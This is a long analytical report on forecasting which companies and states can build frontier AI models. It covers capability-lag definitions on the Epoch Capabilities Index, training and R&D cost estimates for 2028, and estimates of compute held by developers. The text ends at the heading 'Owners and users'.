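# Forecasting which organizations can reach the AI frontier from compute, capital, talent and data

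## What is being forecast, and what counts as reaching the frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at its date, and a frontier developer is an organization that has built such a model itself. Building one takes computing power, money, skilled people and data in amounts that few organizations can assemble. Much of this preparation is publicly visible months or years before there is a model to test. Forecasters can use it to estimate which companies or states will reach the frontier, and by when.

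### From chips to a finished model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, a cluster of chips runs the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each token from the ones before it and adjusting the parameters slightly after every batch to reduce the error. In post-training, developers make this text predictor useful by training it on examples of good answers and by having it attempt tasks whose results a program can check, reinforcing whatever led to success. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 work through a long chain of steps before they answer, and much of their ability comes from training on these checkable tasks.

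Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

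FLOP measure the amount of computation performed. Forecasters measure the hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak speed of a given stock of AI chips of any make. One H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of peak for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than it took to train GPT-4. The 40% and the 100 days are usually guesses, so a chip count gives only a rough estimate of a model's size.

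A developer divides its chips among final training runs, research and inference. The final training run produces the model released to users. Research includes the work before that, such as small trial runs, tests of data mixtures and ideas that fail. Inference means running finished models to answer users. Two companies with equal stocks of chips can therefore have very different amounts of compute left for the final training run.

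Reaching the frontier has four structural prerequisites, which are compute, capital, talent and data. Capital pays for chips, power and salaries before there is any revenue. Talent means the fairly small number of people who know how to make a very large training run succeed. Data ranges from public text to licensed archives and tasks built for training models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* names compute, data and skills as key inputs that are strongly concentrated. We include capital because it can buy the other three, though not instantly.

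### What makes the forecast structural

Most judgments about who is ahead start from existing models and extend the trend in their scores. A structural forecast starts earlier, from chips ordered, money raised and people hired. The difference matters for a company like Thinking Machines, an American company whose first models in Epoch AI's data date from July 2026. Before then, it had no scores from which to extend a trend.

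Governments have practical reasons to want the earlier kind of forecast. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to make it open-weight, with parameters anyone could download, by July 27. That gave the British and American government testing bodies eleven days before the planned download date, and they published a *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An office that expects a new entrant a year ahead has that year to prepare its tests. Competition authorities care whether new firms can still enter. Trade and security policymakers care how far China is behind the United States. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. Legislators who attach duties to a training-compute threshold are making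 assumptions about which organizations will cross it.

These users do not all need forecasts of the same event, and "reaching the frontier" is too vague for any of them. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about a company can still give it probabilities of 20% and 80% because one is thinking of a record-breaking model and the other of a respectable one.

### Four candidate definitions

The simplest definition of reaching the frontier is completing a training run above a fixed amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. This threshold is precise but becomes outdated. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate, about a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet scored about eleven points higher than GPT-4 on the index described below. A higher threshold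 does not help much. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 3 and Grok 4 (both from xAI, now SpaceXAI) exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, while GPT-5 falls short at 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it was the best model in the world by Epoch's scores when it came out in August 2025.

A relative definition does not go out of date. Under it, a developer qualifies if its largest training run is within a factor of ten of the largest anyone has made. The factor of ten is a convention, wide enough to cover most of the error in the compute estimates. In late 2025 the largest run was Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which put the threshold at 5.0 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 narrowly exceeded it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4.2 × 10²⁴, used less than a tenth of the threshold, yet it came within a point of Grok 4's score four months after Grok 4's release.

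Both compute definitions have a worse fault in that compute is also the forecaster's main evidence. A forecast that organizations with many chips will make large training runs is therefore close to a tautology. People want to know whether the chips produce capability. Grok 4 used over seven times GPT-5's estimated compute but scored three points lower, which suggests that the capability developers get from a given amount of compute varies a lot. The definitions are also hard to apply because developers have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use. Epoch AI's spring 2026 data include no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

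The third candidate is a maximum capability lag. The lag is the number of months between the first model anywhere to reach a given level of capability and the developer's first model at that level. A developer is at the frontier if its lag is below a stated limit. Measuring the lag requires an index that puts models from different years on one scale.

A fourth definition, the OECD's "AI Economic Frontier", consists of the models that offer the highest performance available at their price. By the OECD's count, the number of organizations developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Over about three years, the number of developers reaching the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8. This is the right measure for a competition authority because it captures what buyers can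 choose from, but it is an odd test of who can build the most capable systems. A small, cheap model can be on the frontier because it is good value, and a very strong one can be left off because a rival is slightly better at the same price. A place on this frontier typically lasts only a few months, so a firm can drop off without becoming less capable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The lag definition depends on the quality of the index used to measure capability. The most useful index for this purpose is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one, because models soon score near 100% on it. The ECI addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams.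 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach.

Each model *m* has one unknown, its capability *C*. Each benchmark *b* has two: its difficulty *D* and its slope *α*. As set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published benchmark scores, without using release dates, companies or compute. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5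 (August 2025) scores 150. Each model also gets an uncertainty interval. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Since the first reasoning models, the best score has climbed by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training.

The index rises steadily enough to measure in months how far models trail the frontier. Up to December 2025, every top-scoring model came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, made the same comparison for open-weight models and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly up from three months in their group's October 2025 analysis. The average gap was eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearer seven months than four, so a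 forecaster should choose either months or points and not convert freely between them.

Epoch's scores now run to mid-August 2026, so the lag can be updated. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July. The first model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, on March 5, a little over four months earlier. Measured the same way, the lag of Moonshot's successive best models fell from 6.7 months in November 2025 to 5.7, 5.1 and then 4.4 months in July 2026. These figures aren't comparable with the seven-month average. This method puts DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 only about a month behind OpenAI's o1, whereas Epoch's minimum lag for any Chinese model is four months, so Epoch must be using a stricter definition of "catching up" or older scores.

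Other assessors mostly give similar estimates. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is close to the eight and a half months given by the ECI, a separate aggregate. The UK's institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi guessed that K3 was six months behind, and at least four.

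Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagrees sharply. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce covered the report in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, and its headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks. A rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the claim some support. On that index, K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out on June 9, so the lag was about five weeks.

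K3's lag is five weeks on one index and four months on another, partly because the indexes differ in which versions of a model they count. GPT-5.4 Pro is a costly high-effort version of GPT-5.4. Without the Pro versions, the first model on Epoch's list to match K3 is GPT-5.5, released on April 23, and the lag falls below three months. The lag also depends on which tasks are tested. Axios noted that K3 beat both Fable 5 and Sol in a test of front-end coding, while UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks.

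### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

The table applies the four definitions to seven developers. The compute columns give the name or date of the model behind each verdict, and those models are old. Meta's entry uses the company's own figure of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of July 2024. Epoch also has estimates for earlier Google and Mistral models, but they reveal little about the current ones, so the table leaves the compute cells for those two developers open. The lag column shows the lag of each developer's highest-scoring model in Epoch's data, measured at that model's release, with the developer's smallest lag for any release from January to August 2026 in brackets. The OECD does not name its eight developers, so the price column uses the nearest equivalent, the labs on Artificial Analysis's (2026) September frontier of capability against cost per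 task. The last column adds what happened afterwards, based on the same firm's ranking of labs and on Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

| Developer | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | At least a tenth of Grok 4's compute | ECI lag in months | On the cost frontier | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes (GPT-5) | yes, narrowly | 0 (0) | yes | joint first in September |
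| Anthropic | yes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | no, on a February 2025 model | 0 (0) | yes | joint first in September |
| Google | left open | left open | 5 (2) | no | seventh in September, level with GPT-6 Astra in October |
| Meta | yes (Llama 3.1 405B) | no, on a July 2024 model | 6 (5) | yes | third in September, level with GPT-6 Astra in October |
| SpaceXAI | yes (Grok 4) | yes | 6 (3) | no | fourth in September |
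| Moonshot | no (Kimi K2.5) | no | 4 (4) | no | fifth in September |
| Mistral | left open | left open | 16 (16) | no | new model in October, still well behind |

OpenAI is the only developer that passes every test. Anthropic and Meta fail the relative compute test, but they are judged by models roughly two years old, so the result mainly reflects how outdated public compute figures are. Moonshot fails both compute tests when judged by Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, probably took far more compute, but Moonshot's lag is short either way. The four labs on the cost frontier were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that few people would place ahead of Google.

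The five-month lag in the Google row reflects Google's release calendar more than what it could build, because its newest scored model in August was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its line of smaller, cheaper models. Google had held the record outright in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. By mid-October, Lambert was placing its Gemini 4 Argon alongside GPT-6 Astra and Meta's new Muse Wonder, with only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ahead. Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, where DeepSeek's August model had scored 36. If those two scores come from comparable versions of the index, Mistral's lag had dropped to about eight months.

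The number of frontier developers depends heavily on the cutoff, and also on the period counted. Based on each developer's best release from June to August 2026, a three-month cutoff gives two frontier developers among all those in Epoch's data, not only the seven in the table. A six-month cutoff gives six, nine months gives nine, and twelve months gives eleven. Counting any release since January raises the six-month total to eight, because SpaceXAI and Z.ai qualified earlier in the year but not from June to August.

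### The event to forecast

Capability lag is the best basis for a structural forecast. From here on, an organization reaches the frontier if, *by a stated date, it releases a model that it trained itself and that outscores, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, every model released more than six months before it.* This test measures what people care about, applies to developers that disclose nothing about their compute, and becomes harder to meet as the leading models improve. One qualifying release in the period is enough, so a company like Google doesn't drop in and out of the frontier between releases. Of the seven developers above, all but Mistral met the test between January and August 2026.

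The six-month cutoff is a judgment call. It is short enough to exclude a developer that is a full generation behind, and long enough that a company need not hold the record to qualify. But several developers are close together near the cutoff. In August, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 missed it by a week and by 0.07 points on an index whose 90% interval for that model is almost four points wide. A careful forecaster will therefore also give a probability for a twelve-month cutoff. If the two probabilities are far apart, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of cutoff.

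The wording also has to specify which version of the model counts, when the answer falls due, and which edition of the index applies. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, settled the first two by asking what score Gemini 3.5 Pro would get on the ECI in its "maximum publicly available configuration" within 60 days of release. The Artificial Analysis index was at version 4.3 in September and at version 5.0 by early November, when Raschka added the new scores to his gallery of models. A question that names only the index therefore leaves open which version settles it.

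Using the ECI for a forecast has drawbacks. Existing scores can change because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 in the data for the May comparison of open and closed models but 152.6 in the data for September's. Its measured lag grew from about two months to nearly five, though the model itself had not changed. A forecast can avoid this problem by specifying the date on which the score will be read. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges that developers can tune their models to the tests and that open-weight developers seem to do so more, in which case the measured gap between open and closed models is too small. Google DeepMind funded the method paper and some of its researchers helped write it, which is a possible conflict of interest when the index ranks Google, although Epoch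 runs the index independently.

A more basic complaint is that one number cannot describe abilities that vary by task. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, fits four skills instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Someone worried specifically about hacking should forecast a lag on hacking tests rather than on a single scale. A single scale loses some detail but is still usable for forecasting who can build a leading general-purpose model.

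Two further weaknesses have no good fix. First, the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that keeps its best system in-house for half a year looks half a year behind. Second, the same lag in months is a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Six months of lag meant about three points on the index at the pace of the older models and means about seven at the pace since reasoning models arrived. Zvi made this point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, "but the months are denser now." A developer can therefore keep the same lag and pass the test every year while its models fall further behind in capability.

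## Estimating what entry will cost in a given year

Entry cost is what an organization must spend to field a frontier model by a stated date. Most published estimates cover only the final training run, because outsiders can reconstruct its cost from the number of chips and the length of the run. That estimate is a sensible starting point, but the full budget a new entrant needs can be ten or more times higher.

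### The cost of the final training run

The standard method comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They took models that had ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release and priced the chips, servers and networking behind each one. A developer still has its chips when a run ends, so they charged the run only for the value that the hardware lost in the meantime, which is its amortized cost. They assumed that this value falls as fast as newer chips improve, by a factor of 10^0.14 (about 1.4) a year. The amortized cost of the hardware is then roughly

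$$\text{cost} \approx \text{value per chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and the last factor comes to about 0.32. Suppose that ten thousand H100s run for 100 days, and that each costs $40,000 with its share of servers and networking. The hardware costs $400 million to buy, and the run uses up about $35 million of that. Electricity is extra but small. Across the sample it averaged 9% of the total, against 44% for the chips themselves.

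For GPT-4, the method gives an amortized cost of $40 million for the training run and $800 million to buy the hardware. Across the sample, the amortized cost grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The growth rate is the same in the team's June 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, which used 45 models, and in the revised paper, which used 41. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high and grew at nearly the same rate. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

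That projection rests on models released before 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, now shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year. This rate fits the dashboard's other figures. Training compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, so spending has to grow about 3.4 times. The 2024 study's estimate of 2.4 may be lower partly because it includes Google's in-house chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess. Without them, its estimate was about three. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses a range of two to three and a half, which covers both estimates.

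The cost of the most expensive *known* training run has grown more slowly than either rate implies. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which puts it near $400 million. If it had grown 2.4 times a year, it would have reached about $740 million by then, and at 3.5 times a year, $2.6 billion.

A rough check on Grok 4, the largest known run in late 2025, supports the lower figure. The usual conversion from operations to dollars is

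$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Grok 4's training compute of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $700 million to rent on H100s at 40% utilization and $2 an hour. Halving that to approximate the amortized cost gives about $350 million. This is below the trend, probably partly because compute figures for 2026 models are missing. But developers have also been shifting money away from the final training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while its total spending on research and development (R&D) compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Tracking only the final runs would therefore have made the frontier appear to be getting cheaper.

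### Experiments, failed runs and staff

OpenAI's 2024 accounts are the clearest evidence of where the rest of the money goes. Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate that the company spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released over roughly the same period. The biggest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. Epoch's estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million, a tenth of its estimate for R&D compute spending.

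The $5 billion figure is uncertain because the documents spread research compute over "multiple years" at $1 billion a year, and Epoch guessed that this meant two years. If it meant three, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would be about 8%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Even with these uncertainties, most of the money was spent on things other than final runs.

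One company's figures for one year may not be representative. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%.

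The remainder paid for research, including synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need less research because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that both companies still had to pay for experiments despite copying, which is more useful for estimating costs.

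These shares imply a total of four to ten times the cost of the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a multiple of only 1.2 to 4 for all the compute that goes into a model, including failed attempts. Their estimate covers the work on one model and is based on GPT-3, two open projects from 2022 and Meta's computing infrastructure. The newer estimate covers everything a company's researchers do in a year, including basic research that may not be useful until two models later, if ever. An entrant has to fund the whole company, so the newer multiple is the better guide.

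Staff are the other large item. In the 2024 study, researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models with their equity included, and 19% to 33% without it. GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors, and Google's Gemini Ultra had 941. The proportions in company accounts are similar. Figures collected by Epoch AI show that staff made up 25% of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and 28% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. At Anthropic, the share for 2025 was at most 41%, because the $2.9 billion counted as staff spending also includes other costs.

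### One estimate for 2028, made two ways

For an organization that wants to train at the leaders' scale in mid-2028, the final-run method starts from the record of about $400 million in mid-2026 and applies two years of growth, at 2.4 times a year in the low case and 3.5 times in the high case. The program method then doubles the result to convert amortized cost to rental prices, divides by the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs (MiniMax's share in the low case, OpenAI's in the high case), and adds staff costs as a quarter of the total.

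| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, amortized | $2.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| The same run at rental prices | $4.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| A year of R&D compute | $20 billion | $102 billion |
| A year of R&D compute and staff | $27 billion | $136 billion |

The second method's estimate is 12 to 28 times the first's. Most of the gap comes from research, which raises the estimate by a factor of four to ten. Switching to rental prices doubles it. Rental prices are appropriate for a newcomer because even the leaders have mostly rented. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, and Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). An entrant that buys its hardware pays earlier and in larger amounts. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of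 AI*.

Current budgets suggest that the low case is too low. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third, but those sums include the compute used to serve customers. If R&D still takes 60% of compute spending, as it did in 2025, Anthropic's third-quarter pace works out to about $24 billion a year for R&D. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, as Epoch AI reported. A similar split would put its R&D compute at about $27 billion. R&D's share has probably fallen at both companies as their sales have grown, but they may still be spending as much already as the low case allows for 2028.

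A forecaster can project from there using the growth in spending on new AI chips. The computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, which means spending grows about 1.7-fold at the current rate of improvement in performance per dollar. At that pace, $25 billion would become about $70 billion in two years, which is within the range in the table. Staff cost is the weakest part of the estimate. A quarter of the total is plausible for a small company, but payrolls are unlikely to grow as fast as chip orders, and Cottier and colleagues warned against applying that share to future models.

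These estimates give the cost of matching the leaders, which is more than the six-month test requires. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the policy researcher Haydn Belfield expected training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. Belfield concluded that no start-up, academic group or open-source group could raise that much, and that only the largest technology companies and their partners would remain. The spending forecast has held up better than the conclusion about who could compete. Moonshot, founded in 2023, passed the six-month test in January 2026 with far less compute than the leaders.

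Z.ai, which also passed the test in 2026 by this cheaper route, spent about $300 million in the first half of 2025, excluding inference, or some $600 million a year. Its final runs cost less than $30 million a year, which thousands of companies could afford. If the cost of staying within six months grows as fast as the cost of the largest runs, Z.ai's annual budget would reach $8 billion by 2028 at the slower rate and $26 billion at the faster one. That assumes followers can keep learning from the leaders as cheaply as they do now. For the event defined earlier, $8 billion to $26 billion a year is a better starting estimate of entry cost than the table, which shows what it would take to compete for first place.

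### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper and the frontier does not

The common observation that AI is getting cheaper to build is about matching a fixed level of capability, so it is consistent with the rising cost of reaching the frontier. Training a model as good as GPT-4 costs less every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation, as DeepSeek-V3 showed. On one common set of estimates, hardware improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, which together cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million run would cost well under $1 million three years later.

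*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better compute efficiency. More organizations can afford to train a model of any given performance, which is the access effect, and every organization can get a better model for its existing budget, which is the performance effect. The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to discover new capabilities first and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

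Suppose one company spends ten times as much as another on training and neither changes its budget. If each dollar goes 3.9 times as far every year, the poorer company matches the richer one's current model after about 20 months. By then the richer company has advanced by the same amount, so efficiency gains let more companies reach the old capability but leave the lag at 20 months. If only the richer company raises its spending, the lag grows.

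The date in a forecasting question therefore matters as much as the sum. The number of organizations that could train a GPT-4-class model grows every year, but the number within six months of the leader may shrink.

### Whether diminishing returns will close the gap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that capabilities will converge even if budgets do not. Their model compares a leader whose spending grows 3.57 times a year with a "meek" developer that always has $1,000 for training. The two start with equal budgets and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, at the rates of 1.4 and 2.8 given above. The measure of performance is training loss, which tells how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls with compute *C* according to a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs:

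$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, which reflects how unpredictable text is. The other term shrinks by only 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, so each further reduction in loss costs the leader more. If $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, the difference in loss between the two developers peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million on a run, and the difference has fallen to 0.09.

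The timing of the peak depends on the exponent. With the flatter curve from an earlier scaling study, it comes after about ten years instead of three. The conclusion depends more on three other assumptions. First, the meek developer gets every algorithmic improvement immediately and for free, although the leading companies publish less than they used to and some improvements work best at large scale. Second, both developers train models to predict the same fixed body of text. Third, the $1,000 pays only for the training run, and the model leaves out research, which takes most of a real developer's budget.

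Even under the model's assumptions, a loss difference of 0.09 may matter in practice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 30 after ten years, which is only a sentence or two.

Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy much further. If any error makes the whole task fail, a model that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right completes it 13% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues modeled this effect by raising benchmark scores to the power of the number of steps, up to five. More steps made the leader's advantage last longer but lowered its peak. They attribute the lower peak to their data, in which no model scored above 80%, so even the best completes five steps only a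 third of the time.

The objection is stronger for models that rarely make mistakes. The length of task that such a model can finish half the time is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so halving even a very low error rate doubles the length. The relative task lengths of two models therefore depend on the ratio of their error rates, which grows in this mathematical model. If errors are proportional to the part of the loss that compute can remove, the leader's model handles tasks about twice as long as the meek developer's when the loss gap peaks, and seven times as long after ten years. That proportionality is a guess, and errors that a model corrects would matter less. But the example shows that capabilities can diverge on long tasks while the difference in loss shrinks.

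Gundlach and colleagues accept part of this. They note that tokens involving arithmetic are a tiny share of all text, yet a model must learn arithmetic to predict them. They are also unsure whether their results apply to models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, methods that now produce much of the progress. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best. But when Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough proxy for training cost, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

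The measured lags of four to seven months are weaker evidence for convergence than they appear, because they mostly concern developers whose budgets are growing. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and it found their lag roughly constant. With the growth rates in the convergence model, a developer that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about ten months behind. The actual lags are shorter, which fits Epoch's tentative guess that training on the leaders' outputs makes up for part of the disadvantage. If such training cut a tenfold gap to an effective threefold one, the expected lag would be five months, even without diminishing returns.

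A developer with a fixed budget would do far worse on the same measure. Each year its budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute as the year before, but the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold, so the developer falls almost six months further behind. It would fail a six-month test from early in the second year. After ten years it is nearly five years behind, although the difference in loss has shrunk to less than half its peak.

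## Measuring who has the compute

Compute is the easiest of the four prerequisites to estimate from outside. Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, but a large cluster draws as much electricity as a city and appears in the accounts of the companies that supply it, rent it out and pay for it. Outsiders estimate compute from disclosed power capacity, the mix of chips on sale, spending on cloud services, company filings, and permits and satellite images of data centers.

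### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over time in units of power. Epoch AI reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

The conversion depends first on whether the gigawatts measure IT power, which is the peak draw of servers and networking, or the power of the whole facility, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high because it includes cooling. Epoch gives IT power a 90% probability. If the gigawatts covered the whole facility, OpenAI would have little more than a million H100e, which is hard to reconcile with how much it spent.

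An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and other IT equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. Accounts from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, support the H100 figure. Epoch AI notes that the company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts (MW) in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip.

OpenAI has not disclosed its mix of chips. Epoch assumes that each year's additions mirrored what Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier, which gives roughly 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. Leaving out older chips, the computing power per megawatt is then

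$$\frac{1.48 \times 1 + 1 \times 2.53 \ \text{H100e}}{1.48 \times 1453 + 1 \times 2090 \ \text{watts}} \approx 945 \ \text{H100e per MW}$$

and 1,900 MW comes to 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's full model includes some older, less efficient A100s and the uncertainty in every input. Its median is 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The chip mix matters a good deal. The same 1,900 MW would hold 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200.

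Spending provides a check that doesn't use the power figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the fleet grew throughout 2025, the year's total understates the annual rate OpenAI was paying by December. If spending grew smoothly, that rate had reached about $24 billion. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, this would rent 1.64 million H100e, which is also the median of Epoch's spending model. Dividing the $16.3 billion by the same price would give only 1.1 million.

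The agreement is reassuring, but the spending model's range is wide (1.14 to 2.41 million) because outsiders don't know what OpenAI paid per hour. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

Estimates for other developers rely on more indirect evidence. For Anthropic, Epoch uses an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, a figure OpenAI had a motive to understate. About half of that capacity was probably Trainium2, an Amazon chip that gives only about 750 H100e per MW. One Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic seems to have largely to itself, held about 470,000 H100e, so a total above one million H100e is plausible. Spending data fit the memo's figure less well, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about 75% of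 OpenAI's power capacity. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the difference.

Satellite images are most useful for establishing when capacity was added. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, disclosed 1.0 GW of capacity for the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for December 2025. Epoch estimates from images that SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis still had only its first 110,000 chips in January. Permits provide earlier information because they show a site's planned capacity before the equipment arrives.

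All these estimates use the H100e, a unit that counts peak 8-bit operations and ignores memory and software. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. H100e counts are therefore a better guide to training capacity than to inference capacity.

### Owners and users

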